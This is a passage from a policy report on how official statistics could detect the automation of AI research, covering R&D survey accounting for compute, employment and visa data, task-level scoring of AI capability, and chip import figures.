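Much of the delay arises after companies have answered. NCSES also runs the Annual Business Survey with the Census Bureau. For the 2023 data, the Census Bureau contacted companies in July 2024 and closed the collection in December 2024, and the results came out 20 months later, on 17 August 2026 (NCSES, 2026). Checking, imputation and confidentiality review take time, but a faster release would not require companies to answer sooner.

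### Where compute goes

When a company buys chips for research, the BERD Survey records the purchase as capital expenditure, separate from research expense. The research total includes only the chips' depreciation, the part of the purchase price that the company charges to each year of their life. In 2023 companies bought $38 billion of land, buildings, equipment and software for research, and NCSES counted $26.6 billion of depreciation in the research total.

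Rented cloud capacity is a running cost, so it should count immediately as research expense. Two labs using the same chips can therefore report different amounts if one rents them and the other owns them.

Suppose two labs each spend $200 million a year on researchers and use identical computing capacity. One buys its chips for $1 billion and writes them off evenly over five years, which adds $200 million a year in depreciation. It also pays $50 million a year for power and space, so its annual research expense is $450 million. The other lab rents the same capacity for $350 million a year and reports $550 million.

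International comparisons leave out depreciation and instead count the full purchase price in the year of purchase. Under that rule, the first lab reports $1.25 billion in the year it buys the chips and $250 million in the next.

| | Lab that buys chips, first year | Same lab, second year | Lab that rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, US rule | $450 million | $450 million | $550 million |
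| Compute's share | 56% | 56% | 64% |
| Research spending, international rule | $1,250 million | $250 million | $550 million |
| Compute's share | 84% | 20% | 64% |

Compute's share ranges from 20% to 84%, even though both labs do the same research with the same people. In the previous section's worked example, going from no AI use to heavy use changed the capital share by at most two percentage points. Under the US rule, a lab that switched from renting chips to buying them would appear to have cut its research by 18%.

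The choice of rule hardly matters for the economy as a whole. Switching to the international rule would raise the 2023 total from $722 billion to about $733 billion. The difference is large only for companies whose research depends on expensive equipment that they replace in bursts.

Depreciation also delays the signal. A lab that buys $5 billion of chips in December will report almost none of that as research expense for the year. The purchase would show up at once in answers to the separate question on capital spending, but only if the lab buys the chips. If a cloud company buys them and rents them out, they are not research assets in its accounts. This may be part of the reason companies in the information industry, which includes software and data processing, reported only $7.8 billion of capital purchases for research in 2023. A company that uses the same chips for research and for customers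 also has to decide how to divide the cost.

The questionnaire does not appear, from NCSES's description, to have a separate line for cloud rental, AI subscriptions or internal inference. The costs described include salaries and benefits, depreciation, and royalties and licensing fees. A lab might report a subscription to another company's model under licensing fees or under other costs. Internal inference would be part of a larger cloud bill if the lab rented machines, or spread over depreciation and electricity if it used its own chips. If a lab replaced a researcher with an agent, its salary spending would fall, and the agent's cost would be mixed with the cost of training runs in other lines.

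NCSES could still calculate something like the capital share for a company that does nothing but AI research, since all of its research costs are AI costs. The published AI tables do not allow this calculation because they divide AI spending by industry, company size and who paid for the research, but not by type of cost.

### What confidentiality hides

The Census Bureau promises companies that it will not reveal their answers, which makes it hard to publish figures for an industry that a few labs dominate. Suppose an industry has three companies doing AI research, which spend $5 billion, $300 million and $100 million. If the Bureau published the total of $5.4 billion, the second-largest company could subtract its own spending and learn that the largest spent at most $5.1 billion. If it also knew that the third company was small, it could estimate the largest company's spending to within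 about 2%.

The Bureau prevents this by printing a letter D in place of the amount. It usually has to hide a second figure as well, or readers could work out the first by subtraction. In the 2022 AI table, three industries outside manufacturing have a D: online shopping, transport and warehousing, and a group of remaining industries. Subtracting the other industries' amounts from the nonmanufacturing total leaves about $1.5 billion for the three together. If the Bureau had hidden only online shopping, the same subtraction would have revealed its exact amount.

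For 2017 to 2021, NCSES replaced most of the hidden figures with ranges, but some were very wide. The range for AI research in online shopping in 2021 was $0 to $1.77 billion. NCSES has not published ranges for later years.

So far, NCSES has not suppressed the figures for the largest AI industries. It published a figure of $7.7 billion for about 70 companies in the "other information" industry in 2022, up from $4.4 billion for about 30 companies the year before. This could change if one or two labs come to dominate an industry's total. It is also hard to predict which industry a lab will be counted in, because NCSES classifies each company by the activity on which it does the most research. A lab could count as a software publisher or as a scientific research company, and reclassifying it would move its whole budget from one industry to the other.

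Business research in general is concentrated in companies with large research budgets. According to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, companies with research budgets of at least $100 million accounted for $521 billion of the $635 billion that companies spent on their own research in 2023. The national AI total will probably remain publishable because it covers thousands of companies, but it mixes in speech recognition, chip design and demand forecasting.

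Census Bureau analysts see much more of the survey data than the public does. They run several hundred automated checks on the answers, about a third of which look for unusual values. If a lab's compute costs tripled while its payroll stayed flat, an analyst checking for data-entry errors might be the first official to notice. The analyst could ask the company to confirm the number but could not publish it. Outside researchers can apply to use the individual answers at secure data centres, but the Bureau reviews anything they want to release.

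### Very small companies

The BERD Survey covers only companies with ten or more employees, so it would miss a research company run by five people and thousands of AI agents. NCSES measures research spending at such companies through the Annual Business Survey, which went to 330,000 businesses for 2023. NCSES combines the two surveys when it calculates national totals, so those totals would include the company's spending, but the BERD Survey's AI tables would not.

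The Annual Business Survey has also asked businesses of every size whether they do or fund AI research, but not how much they spend on it. NCSES's *Companies performing or funding artificial intelligence technology R&D, by company size* counts 50,367 such businesses in 2021. About 15,450 of them had ten or more employees, roughly four times the 3,790 companies that the BERD Survey found that year.

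Some of this gap exists because the larger count includes companies that only paid others to do AI research, while the BERD Survey leaves out companies with less than $50,000 of research. NCSES also warns that it designed the BERD Survey to measure spending and that the survey's company counts are less reliable. Even so, a fourfold difference suggests that many businesses are unsure what AI research is, so a sudden rise in the number of companies claiming to do it would be weak evidence of any real change.

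### Other countries and faster figures

Other governments tend to publish sooner but with less detail on AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics usually releases its business research survey about a year after the reference period. EU rules require member states to send preliminary figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, within 10 months and final ones within 18. China's National Bureau of Statistics announces a preliminary total for all research early in the following year and gives a breakdown by industry in the autumn. The standard tables from all three divide research by industry or product and have no line for AI. This gap is significant for China, which NCSES estimates overtook the United States in 2024 as the country that does the most research.

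The OECD has more recent data on the companies with the largest research budgets. Gibson (2026), in *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D*, reports that growth in their spending accelerated sharply in 2025. The figures were published in November 2026, less than eleven months after the year ended. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco study, used the accounts of listed US companies and executives' comments on investor calls. They found that growth in capital spending and research had come entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI.

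Company accounts therefore show the boom much sooner than the BERD Survey. But a listed company's research budget covers all its research, not just AI, and Kalyani and Li's data for 2025 leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed that year.

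## Would employment data show AI researchers being replaced?

Governments count jobs far more often than they measure research spending, and they publish some employment figures within weeks. If AI agents took over AI research, the number of human researchers should eventually fall, though it might rise first because automation makes each researcher more valuable. But AI researchers are hard to identify in the data because the US occupational classification has no category for them.

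### Which occupation a lab researcher belongs to

The closest category to AI researcher is "computer and information research scientists", which covers theorists, designers and inventors in computing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts their number at 37,200 in May 2025, with average pay of $153,930. An engineer who writes training code would more naturally count as a software developer (1,687,890 people, $148,100), and someone who analyses experimental results might count as a data scientist (262,440 people, $126,800).

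Many of the research scientists work outside frontier labs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* reports 35,210 research scientists, of whom 9,890 worked for government and only 2,900 for software publishers.

Visa records show how the labs classify their jobs. Before employing a foreign professional on an H-1B visa, a US company must file an application with the Department of Labor that gives the job's occupation code and wage. America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at OpenAI OpCo, LLC* counts 63 filings by OpenAI for fiscal year 2026, of which only three are for research scientists, 23 for software developers and eight for data scientists. The same site's *H1B Visa Salaries at Anthropic, PBC* lists 50 filings, including three for research scientists, 21 for software developers, three for data scientists and ten for operations research analysts.

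Large technology companies code their jobs in a similar way. The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP, 2026) examined nine months of filings for new employment by Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple. Software developers made up 59.7% of the filings and research scientists 6.0%.

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier labs employ 10,000 people in the United States, with the same mix of jobs as in the 113 filings by OpenAI and Anthropic. They would have about 530 research scientists, 3,900 software developers and 970 data scientists, or 1.4%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the national totals. The Bureau's May 2023 count of research scientists had a standard error of 3.7%, so if the labs dismissed all their research scientists, the drop would be smaller than the sampling error. If the labs classified all 10,000 employees as research scientists, those employees would make up 27% of the occupation,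 so whether job losses at the labs would be visible in the data depends heavily on how employers classify their staff.

Wages have the same problem. The three OpenAI research scientists in the visa filings had an average salary of $333,466. O\*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, on a Labor Department website, reports that the top tenth of the occupation earned $232,120 or more in 2024. Yet the occupation's average pay fell by about 2% between May 2023 and May 2025, so very high pay at a few labs evidently has little effect on the national figure.

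### A survey that averages three years

These occupational figures blur sudden changes because each estimate combines six survey panels. The Bureau contacts a panel of 186,000 to 189,000 workplaces every May and a panel of similar size every November. The May 2025 figures, published on 15 May 2026, use answers going back to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Suppose that in April 2025 employers replaced half of their research scientists with staff in other occupations. If all six panels had equal weight, the estimate for May 2025 would fall by only 8%, because five of the panels came before the change. The estimates for the next three years would be 25%, 42% and 50% below the original level. The last would be published in about May 2029, four years after the change.

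Layoffs would show up sooner than a change in the mix of jobs, because the Bureau adjusts each workplace's total employment to match recent payroll-tax records. About a third of the workplaces it contacts do not respond. For those, and for workplaces outside the sample, the Bureau estimates the mix of jobs from about ten similar workplaces, matched by industry, area, ownership, size and survey panel. A frontier lab has few close equivalents, so if it did not respond, the Bureau might estimate its mix of jobs from those of ordinary software companies.

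There is also no firm baseline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of research scientists will grow by 20% between 2024 and 2034, or about 1.8% a year. Even if growth stopped completely, the shortfall would take years to stand out from the sampling error.

A separate code for AI researchers would help, but it would take years. The survey still uses the 2018 classification, and the next revision is due in 2028. If that revision gave AI researchers their own code, and the Bureau started using it with the November 2028 panel, the Bureau would not have six panels of data using the new code until May 2031. If the publication lag stayed the same, the results would come out in May 2032.

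### Faster counts with less detail

The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate is much quicker, but the country has about 4,200 employees for every research scientist, so very few research scientists are in its sample. *Employed full time* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, gives yearly counts of men working full time in the occupation. The count was 26,000 in 2023, 19,000 in 2024 and 28,000 in 2025. The 27% fall and the 47% rise that followed are probably mostly noise. Anyone who had warned of automation based on the 2024 figure would have had to withdraw the warning a year later.

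Payroll-tax records avoid the sampling problem because nearly every US employer reports its staff numbers and total wages to a state unemployment insurance programme each quarter. The Bureau publishes the totals by industry and county, usually about five months after the quarter ends. But these records do not include occupations, so if a lab replaced 500 researchers with 500 salespeople, its reported employment would not change. The wage totals are also hard to interpret because in most states they include bonuses and exercised stock options. A share sale at one lab could therefore look like a pay rise for a whole local industry.

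### Visa filings as an early source

Visa filings are much more specific, because they name the employer, job title, workplace and wage. On 14 August 2026, the Department of Labor released its file of decisions up to 30 June, a lag of 45 days, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program Statistics* (2026). Some records seem to be visible within days, as a page dated 12 May on the commercial site Ellis (2026) lists cases by employer and job title, including status changes from the day before. Employers can also file up to six months before a job starts, so a filing can come before the hire.

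This probably makes the filings the quickest official source on hiring at a named lab. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which approves the visas, also publishes figures by employer, but only after a later stage of the process. In November, *H-1B Approvals Surge Eightfold at Major Texas Tech Employer* (Bickerton, 2026) reported approvals for the year to 30 September. Mass layoffs may become visible even sooner, because federal law generally requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of them, and states publish the notices, but a lab that only stopped hiring would not have to give notice.

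So far the filings point to growth. Business Today (2026) cites a Business Insider analysis of the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (January to March). Certified applications rose from 10 a year earlier to 59 at Anthropic, and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI. The labs were recruiting more foreign staff while AI was taking over more of their coding. We would expect this if automation made researchers more valuable, but ordinary company growth would have the same effect.

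Immigration policy can also affect how many H-1B applications companies file. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest technology companies filed fewer while the AI labs filed more. President Trump's $100,000 fee for these visas was in force at the time, but a federal judge struck it down in June 2026. Law360's *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits* describes an order telling federal agencies to scrutinise H-1B employers that have laid off US workers. A lab that was replacing researchers with AI might then avoid filing for reasons unrelated to its need for staff. Anthropic lists immigration policy as a risk to investors, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

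The filings are also an imperfect count of jobs, even for foreign staff. The Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026) shows 426,659 applications for 844,209 positions in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, or about two positions per application. Applications tripled between the October–December quarter and the April–June quarter, so it makes sense to compare a quarter only with the same quarter of another year.

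Some filings are for people who already work at the company. Only about half of the 4,205 visas approved for Infosys, an Indian technology company, in fiscal 2026 were for new employment. One employer's figures can also swing widely even when no AI research is involved. Infosys's approvals for new employment fell from 2,489 in 2024 to 257 in 2025, then rose to 2,088 in 2026.

The job and wage details depend on accurate reporting by employers, since the Department of Labor's *Public Disclosure File* (2026) notes that they or their representatives supply the information. The wages exclude stock awards and bonuses, as Outlook Business' *₹4.67 Cr Packages* (2026) notes of Nvidia's filings. Anthropic's three research scientists had an average salary of $215,000, far below OpenAI's figure. The two labs compete for the same people, so part of the gap may come from how each company fills in the form.

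The numbers are also small. If a lab files for an average of three research scientists a quarter, and the filings are independent, it will file for none in about 5% of quarters by chance. A sudden absence of filings would be a reason to ask the lab why, but not enough to conclude that AI had replaced anybody.

| Source | Publication lag | Who is in it | Most useful detail | What could hide a change at a lab |
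|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational wage survey | 12 months | Staff at a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces | Occupation by industry | Three years of answers pooled together |
| Monthly household survey | About 3 weeks, or a month for the yearly occupation figures | People in sampled households | Occupation and age | Very few researchers in the sample |
| Quarterly payroll-tax counts | About 5 months | Nearly all employees | Industry by county | No information on occupation |
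| Visa labour filings | 45 days, possibly days for single cases | Foreign professionals | Employer, job title and wage | Small numbers and changes in visa policy |

### What has happened to young workers

Several economists have looked for signs that AI is affecting employment in general. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, a private payroll company. Its main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

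Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If jobs in the exposed occupations had kept pace, there would have been 110 for every 100 at the start, but there were only 89:

shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 19%

The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

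The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Layoff statistics would not have shown the change. If AI labs behaved the same way, the change would appear in hiring, which is a reason to watch visa filings despite their faults.

It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but 9 points less after Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for education. The smaller difference may mean that something other than AI was hurting graduates, or that AI affects graduates' jobs in particular. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT was released, especially during the pandemic.

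The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same economists trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to a revision of the Census Bureau's population weights. They say their results are descriptive and do not estimate AI's effect.

Other studies have found less. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the household survey and found that unemployment in June to August 2026 had not risen significantly among recent graduates compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total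 headcount had not noticeably fallen.

These studies show that employment data can come out faster than the occupational wage survey does. The ADP figures for June came out on 12 August, six weeks later, and the Stanford group behind them plans monthly updates. Fairlie and Wu published results for August in September. However, these faster sources work best for groups of many thousands of people.

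### Why young programmers are a poor guide to AI research

A bank can replace its junior programmers with a model that a lab finished a year ago, while the lab's own research continues as before. Fewer jobs for young programmers would then reflect how widely companies use AI, not how labs develop it. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so its cause extends well beyond programming.

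The timing does not fit the automation of AI research well either. The gap had reached 15% by July 2025, and only a few months earlier Claude was writing a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. Young programmers could also be doing badly for other reasons, such as companies correcting for overhiring during the pandemic.

Labs may not hire many beginners. The Department of Labor sorts visa filings into four wage levels, and none of the 113 filings by OpenAI and Anthropic was at the lowest level. This may partly reflect high pay at the labs, since the levels depend on wages. Still, entry-level hiring could fall across the country with hardly any change in whom the labs recruit.

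The data on young workers are more useful as evidence about whether AI can automate programming, which is one part of AI research. If AI can do programming that employers used to pay beginners for, labs can probably use it for some of their own programming too. By 2026, however, the labs' reports on their own code had already made that clear.

### Breaking the job into tasks

The number of people in a job can stay the same while the work changes, so economists often look at tasks instead. Their usual source is O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. It covers more than 900 occupations and contains around 20,000 task statements, according to *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026). Of the 19 studies of AI and work that the paper reviewed in depth, 16 used O\*NET.

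In their report for the O\*NET programme, Putka and colleagues propose 16 indices of AI's impact on occupations. They want the indices to depend as little as possible on outside data that a company might stop supplying. Such indices could give governments a regular official measure without the labs' cooperation, but they would describe whole occupations, in which frontier lab employees are a small minority.

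Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that O\*NET's existing task list is too broad to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET lists 15 tasks for research scientists, the first of which is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does would fit that description. If AI learned to debug experiments but still could not choose which ones to run, the description would not help distinguish between those two abilities.

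Epoch AI proposes a separate list for AI research, with six categories and more than sixty tasks. It splits a task in two if AI might plausibly automate the parts at very different times. Each task has a score for how much of it current AI systems can do:

| Score | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives |
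| 3 | Large chunks of the work, under close direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

The "Run" category, one of six, covers carrying out experiments and operating AI systems. It has three groups of tasks: monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping models available to users. Monitoring means watching a training run or test in progress, catching problems, and getting the run working again.

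Suppose a training run starts to go wrong at night. The score might be 2 if an AI system noticed an odd pattern in the measurements and an engineer did everything else. It would be 3 if the system investigated several possible causes while the engineer told it what to check and decided what to do, and 4 if the engineer only asked the system to fix the run and then approved the repair. At 5, the engineer might find out about the problem the next morning, after the system had fixed it.

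Real cases are harder to score. Claude found the faulty setting behind Anthropic's failed training jobs after an engineer gave it the problem. One rater could score this a 4 for diagnosing the fault, but another might reasonably give it a 3 if the task includes noticing the failure and a person did that part.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its scores are quite subjective. Disagreements between raters matter if a government wants to follow the average over time. If one rater scored twenty of sixty tasks one point higher than a colleague did, the first rater's average would be a third of a point higher. A real one-point advance in AI on those twenty tasks would raise the average by the same amount. Having the same people rate fixed examples each time would reduce the problem, though their standards might still drift as they got used to better AI.

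An average can also hide a bottleneck. If AI scored 5 on 59 tasks and 0 on choosing research directions, the average would be 4.9, even though research still depended on people. Epoch AI acknowledges the need to know which tasks AI must take over for progress to speed up sharply. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems might not need to write memos to each other, and future AI research may not resemble the way people work now.

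The list could still make other evidence easier to compare. Epoch AI suggests asking researchers how much AI helps with each task, or sorting records of labs' internal AI use by task. If several labs agreed to take part, a statistical agency could ask them all the same questions and get answers in common terms, which it cannot do with job titles.

### What a European workshop chose to watch

European policymakers are looking for early signs of AI's effects on work too. In June 2026 the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute brought economists, civil servants and civil society groups to Brussels to rank possible indicators. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, report that the participants gave the highest priority to four:

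- vacancies for junior jobs
- exposure to AI and use of it in each occupation
- changes in the structure of firms because of AI
- the share of GDP that goes to labour.

The participants were thinking of the labour market as a whole, and none of these indicators is specific to AI research. Junior vacancies are the most promising for early warning, because employers seem to cut hiring before they cut staff. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that generative AI may lead companies to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling. Changes in firm structure might be more informative if one could observe them inside a lab. For example, research teams might become much smaller while the number of projects grew.

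The workshop also ran into a problem with data access, because figures on AI use come mostly from self-reports by people and businesses, while AI companies hold the actual usage records. Goodger and Wierzbicka want to require AI companies to give researchers access to those records. They also propose a unit in the European Commission's employment directorate that would publish live dashboards instead of occasional reports.

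## What can chip imports and electricity use reveal?

AI agents that do research need chips, and the United States imports much of its AI hardware. Importers must declare their shipments to customs, so trade statistics are based on a nearly full count rather than a sample. They are also among the fastest official figures relevant to AI. Electricity statistics cover the next stage, when the chips start using power.

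### How customs records AI hardware

None of the usual import codes isolates AI accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations that AI models need. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Importers give each product a code from the Harmonized System, an international classification of traded goods. Countries share the first six digits, and the United States adds four more for finer detail.

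Economists at the Federal Reserve chose three six-digit codes as the closest match. The table's examples for each code come from *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026).

| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | A complete Nvidia AI server |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | The board that holds and connects the accelerators in a server |
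| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | A graphics card |

All three codes also cover hardware unrelated to AI. A server that runs a company's payroll can be imported under 8471.50, and a graphics card may be used for gaming. In one ruling, US customs put both a machine-learning server and the trays of processors inside it under 8471.50, so the code doesn't separate finished machines from their components.

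Loose processors have their own code, 8542.31, which covers AI chips and many others. Within it, the United States has a ten-digit code just for GPUs, 8542310040, but the imports recorded under that code are far too small to match the number of chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. De Soyres and colleagues suggest that most GPUs are already inside cards or servers when they cross the border.

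Two countries can also classify the same trade differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes. The United States recorded most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded more under each of the other two. Adding the three codes together partly solves this problem, but anyone watching a single code could mistake a change in classification for a change in trade.

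A finer category has existed since 15 January 2026, when a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips took effect. Importers must now use an extra heading, 9903.79.01, for goods under the three codes that contain a chip meeting set technical parameters, according to guidance from U.S. Customs and Border Protection. *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*, by the customs broker Livingston International, adds that some imports are exempt because of their end use. Customs may therefore hold declarations of what some of the chips are for, which ordinary trade statistics don't show. But the government designed the heading to collect a tariff rather than to count accelerators, and the parameters as first issued had upper as well as lower limits, which excluded the most powerful chips.

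Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, defines AI hardware much more broadly, using a language model to sort the more than 18,000 ten-digit codes by their relevance to AI infrastructure. The Minneapolis Fed, which published the work, notes that the relevant codes include electrical, cooling and telecommunications equipment. On this definition, AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of these goods had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for everything else. This is a good measure of the construction boom, but it includes goods such as cooling units, which are even weaker evidence than servers of what a lab is doing.

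### The latest figures

The monthly US trade report sorts imports into about 140 categories by use instead of listing the codes. Three of the categories hold most of the computing hardware. The latest month for which U.S. Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026) gives full amounts here is July:

| Category | July 2026 | January–July 2026 | Change from January–July 2025 |
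|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | $34.6 billion | $220.8 billion | +101% |
| Computer accessories | $26.8 billion | $133.3 billion | +67% |
| Semiconductors | $13.0 billion | $75.0 billion | +71% |

Growth continued in September, when computer imports rose by another $7.6 billion from the month before and accessories by $5.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Deficit Narrows in September as Imports Set Records* (2026). Someone who watched only the "semiconductors" category would have missed this growth, because semiconductor imports fell by $1.2 billion in the same month, according to *美国9月贸易逆差收窄至1050亿美元，进口创历史新高* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

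The only estimate for October is an early one, which shows record goods imports of $365.3 billion (EconoTimes' *U.S. Goods Imports Hit Record $365.3 Billion in October* (2026)). Imports of capital goods, which include computers and chips, rose 8.5% in a month. A trade analyst quoted by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump, the trade deficit and AI*, attributed the increase in capital goods to AI infrastructure. That is probably right, but the early estimate doesn't show computers separately.

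Much of the hardware comes from Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, or from Mexico, where factories assemble servers for the US market. The two countries account for about half of US trade in AI-related products under Waugh's broad definition. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reports record imports from both in July, with $60.5 billion from Mexico and $25.7 billion from Taiwan. These totals cover all goods, and Mexico's includes many cars.

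Taiwan's own export figures are less diluted by other goods, because two technology categories make up 83% of them. They are also published sooner. On 9 November the finance ministry reported October exports of $96.76 billion, up 58.9% from a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*, 2026). Integrated circuits accounted for $31.2 billion, and the category that includes servers for $47.6 billion, up 72.9%. Exports to the United States rose 55.9% to $32.9 billion (何, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*, 2026).

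Taiwan's publication lag is about nine days. The early US estimate for October came out after 27 days, and the full US report normally takes about five weeks. Worldwide comparisons are slower because they need data from many countries. The analysis de Soyres and colleagues published in February 2026 used data ending in July 2025. By comparison, the BERD Survey takes about 21 months.

US trade data can come out late. A 43-day government shutdown delayed the report for August 2025, which was due on 7 October, according to NCB Capital Markets' *US Trade Deficit Narrows Sharply in August*. The September report came out on 11 December, ten weeks after the month ended. Computer imports fell by $4.7 billion that month, according to the U.S. Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis, but the fall didn't last. By the last quarter of 2025, imports of computers and parts had reached an annual rate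 of $436 billion, up from $226 billion a year earlier (Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Imports of goods* (2026)).

### From dollars to accelerators

To estimate how many accelerators the imports contain, one needs three assumptions:

accelerators = V × a × f / p

V is the value of the imports, a is the share of that value that consists of AI servers, f is the accelerators' share of an AI server's value, and p is the price of one accelerator. Take the $34.6 billion of computers imported in July. Suppose that 70% of this was AI servers, that accelerators made up 70% of their value, and that each cost $40,000. Then

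$34.6 billion × 0.7 × 0.7 / $40,000 ≈ 424,000 accelerators

The assumptions are only rough guesses, and the answer moves a lot when they change:

| Change to the assumptions | Accelerators imported in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 424,000 |
| Each accelerator costs $60,000 | 283,000 |
| Each accelerator costs $30,000 | 565,000 |
| AI servers are 50% of computer imports | 303,000 |
| Accelerators are 60% of a server's value | 363,000 |
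| Computer accessories count too, with the same shares | 752,000 |
| Low case: 50% AI servers, 60% of value, $60,000 each | 173,000 |
| High case: accessories included, 85% AI servers, 80% of value, $30,000 each | 1,392,000 |

The highest estimate is eight times the lowest. The difference depends mostly on whether accessories are included, and there is no clear way to decide, because that category contains both boards full of accelerators and ordinary computer parts.

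Import values are hard to convert into numbers of chips, even for someone who knows what Nvidia charges. Customs generally records the price paid for the goods, without freight or duty. Google designs its own accelerators, so their recorded value may be closer to the cost of making them than to what a similar chip would sell for. A million dollars of imports could then represent several times as many chips as it would at market prices.

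Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from the chip designers' revenue and other evidence of their sales. Early in 2026 it put the world's stock of AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, or the capacity of that many Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip), and found that capacity had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued, the world would add roughly 35 million H100-equivalents during 2026, or just under 3 million a month.

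If each accelerator imported in July was worth 2.5 H100s, the 424,000 accelerators would equal about 1.1 million H100s, a bit over a third of the world's monthly additions. Including accessories raises the share to about two thirds. Either share is believable for the country that leads the world in building AI data centres. The high case comes to 3.5 million H100s, more than the world's monthly total, so at least one of its assumptions is almost certainly wrong.

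Epoch AI's method is better for counting chips because it starts from specific chip models, so there is no need to guess what a shipment contains. But it relies on what companies disclose, usually once a quarter, and a worldwide sales total doesn't show where the chips went. The trade figures are monthly and cover companies that publish nothing. If the two diverged for several months, it would be worth checking whether chips were going to a different country or prices had changed.

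### What the trade figures miss or distort

US import figures leave out chips that are made, packaged and built into servers within the country. But a chip made in Arizona and sent to Taiwan for packaging counts as an import when it returns. US labs can also use data centres abroad, and de Soyres and colleagues note large planned expansions in Asia and the Middle East. A lab could greatly increase its compute by renting capacity there without changing US imports.

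Trade through other countries causes the opposite problem, because the same chip can count as an import twice. An accelerator might arrive from Taiwan, go to Mexico for assembly and come back inside a server. US exports of computer accessories rose by 51% in the first seven months of 2026, which suggests that these round trips could be significant. Subtracting exports roughly corrects for them, and lowers the July figure for computers and accessories together from $61.4 billion to $50.5 billion.

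Smuggled chips are harder to correct for. Some countries cannot legally buy the most advanced US chips, so a smuggler might describe them as something else or send them through a third country, whose imports would then look like growth in its own computing. The Census Bureau acknowledges that traders don't file all the required documents, particularly for exports.

The value of chip trade can rise because prices go up, even if the number of chips doesn't. *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that the finance ministry attributed part of the August record to higher electronics prices. *Taiwan exports hit record high as AI servers and chip price hikes* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry had said much the same about May.

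The US report also gives imports adjusted for price changes, which allows a rough check. Between January and July 2026, the value of capital goods imports rose by 27%, but the price-adjusted amount rose by only 15%. The average price therefore rose by about 10% in six months, and roughly two fifths of the apparent growth was inflation. These figures cover all capital goods, from aircraft engines to medical equipment, so AI hardware prices may have risen by more or less than this. For computers and parts alone, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real Imports of goods* (2026) shows a price-adjusted increase of 63% in 2025, so most of the boom did not come from higher prices.

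Companies may also buy chips well before they need them. AI-related imports surged in early 2025, partly because buyers wanted their goods to arrive before expected tariffs. The US figures count goods when they arrive, even if they go straight into a warehouse. Companies then have to install the machines, and a finished server may sit unused until it has a building or a grid connection.

The delay between a server's import and its first use can make imports a leading indicator of capacity. If a server takes four months to go from the port into service and the trade report takes five weeks, the government has almost three months' notice. If the server arrives only a week before a lab switches it on, the report comes out after the server is already running. The trade figures don't show which of these has happened.

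### Capacity is not use

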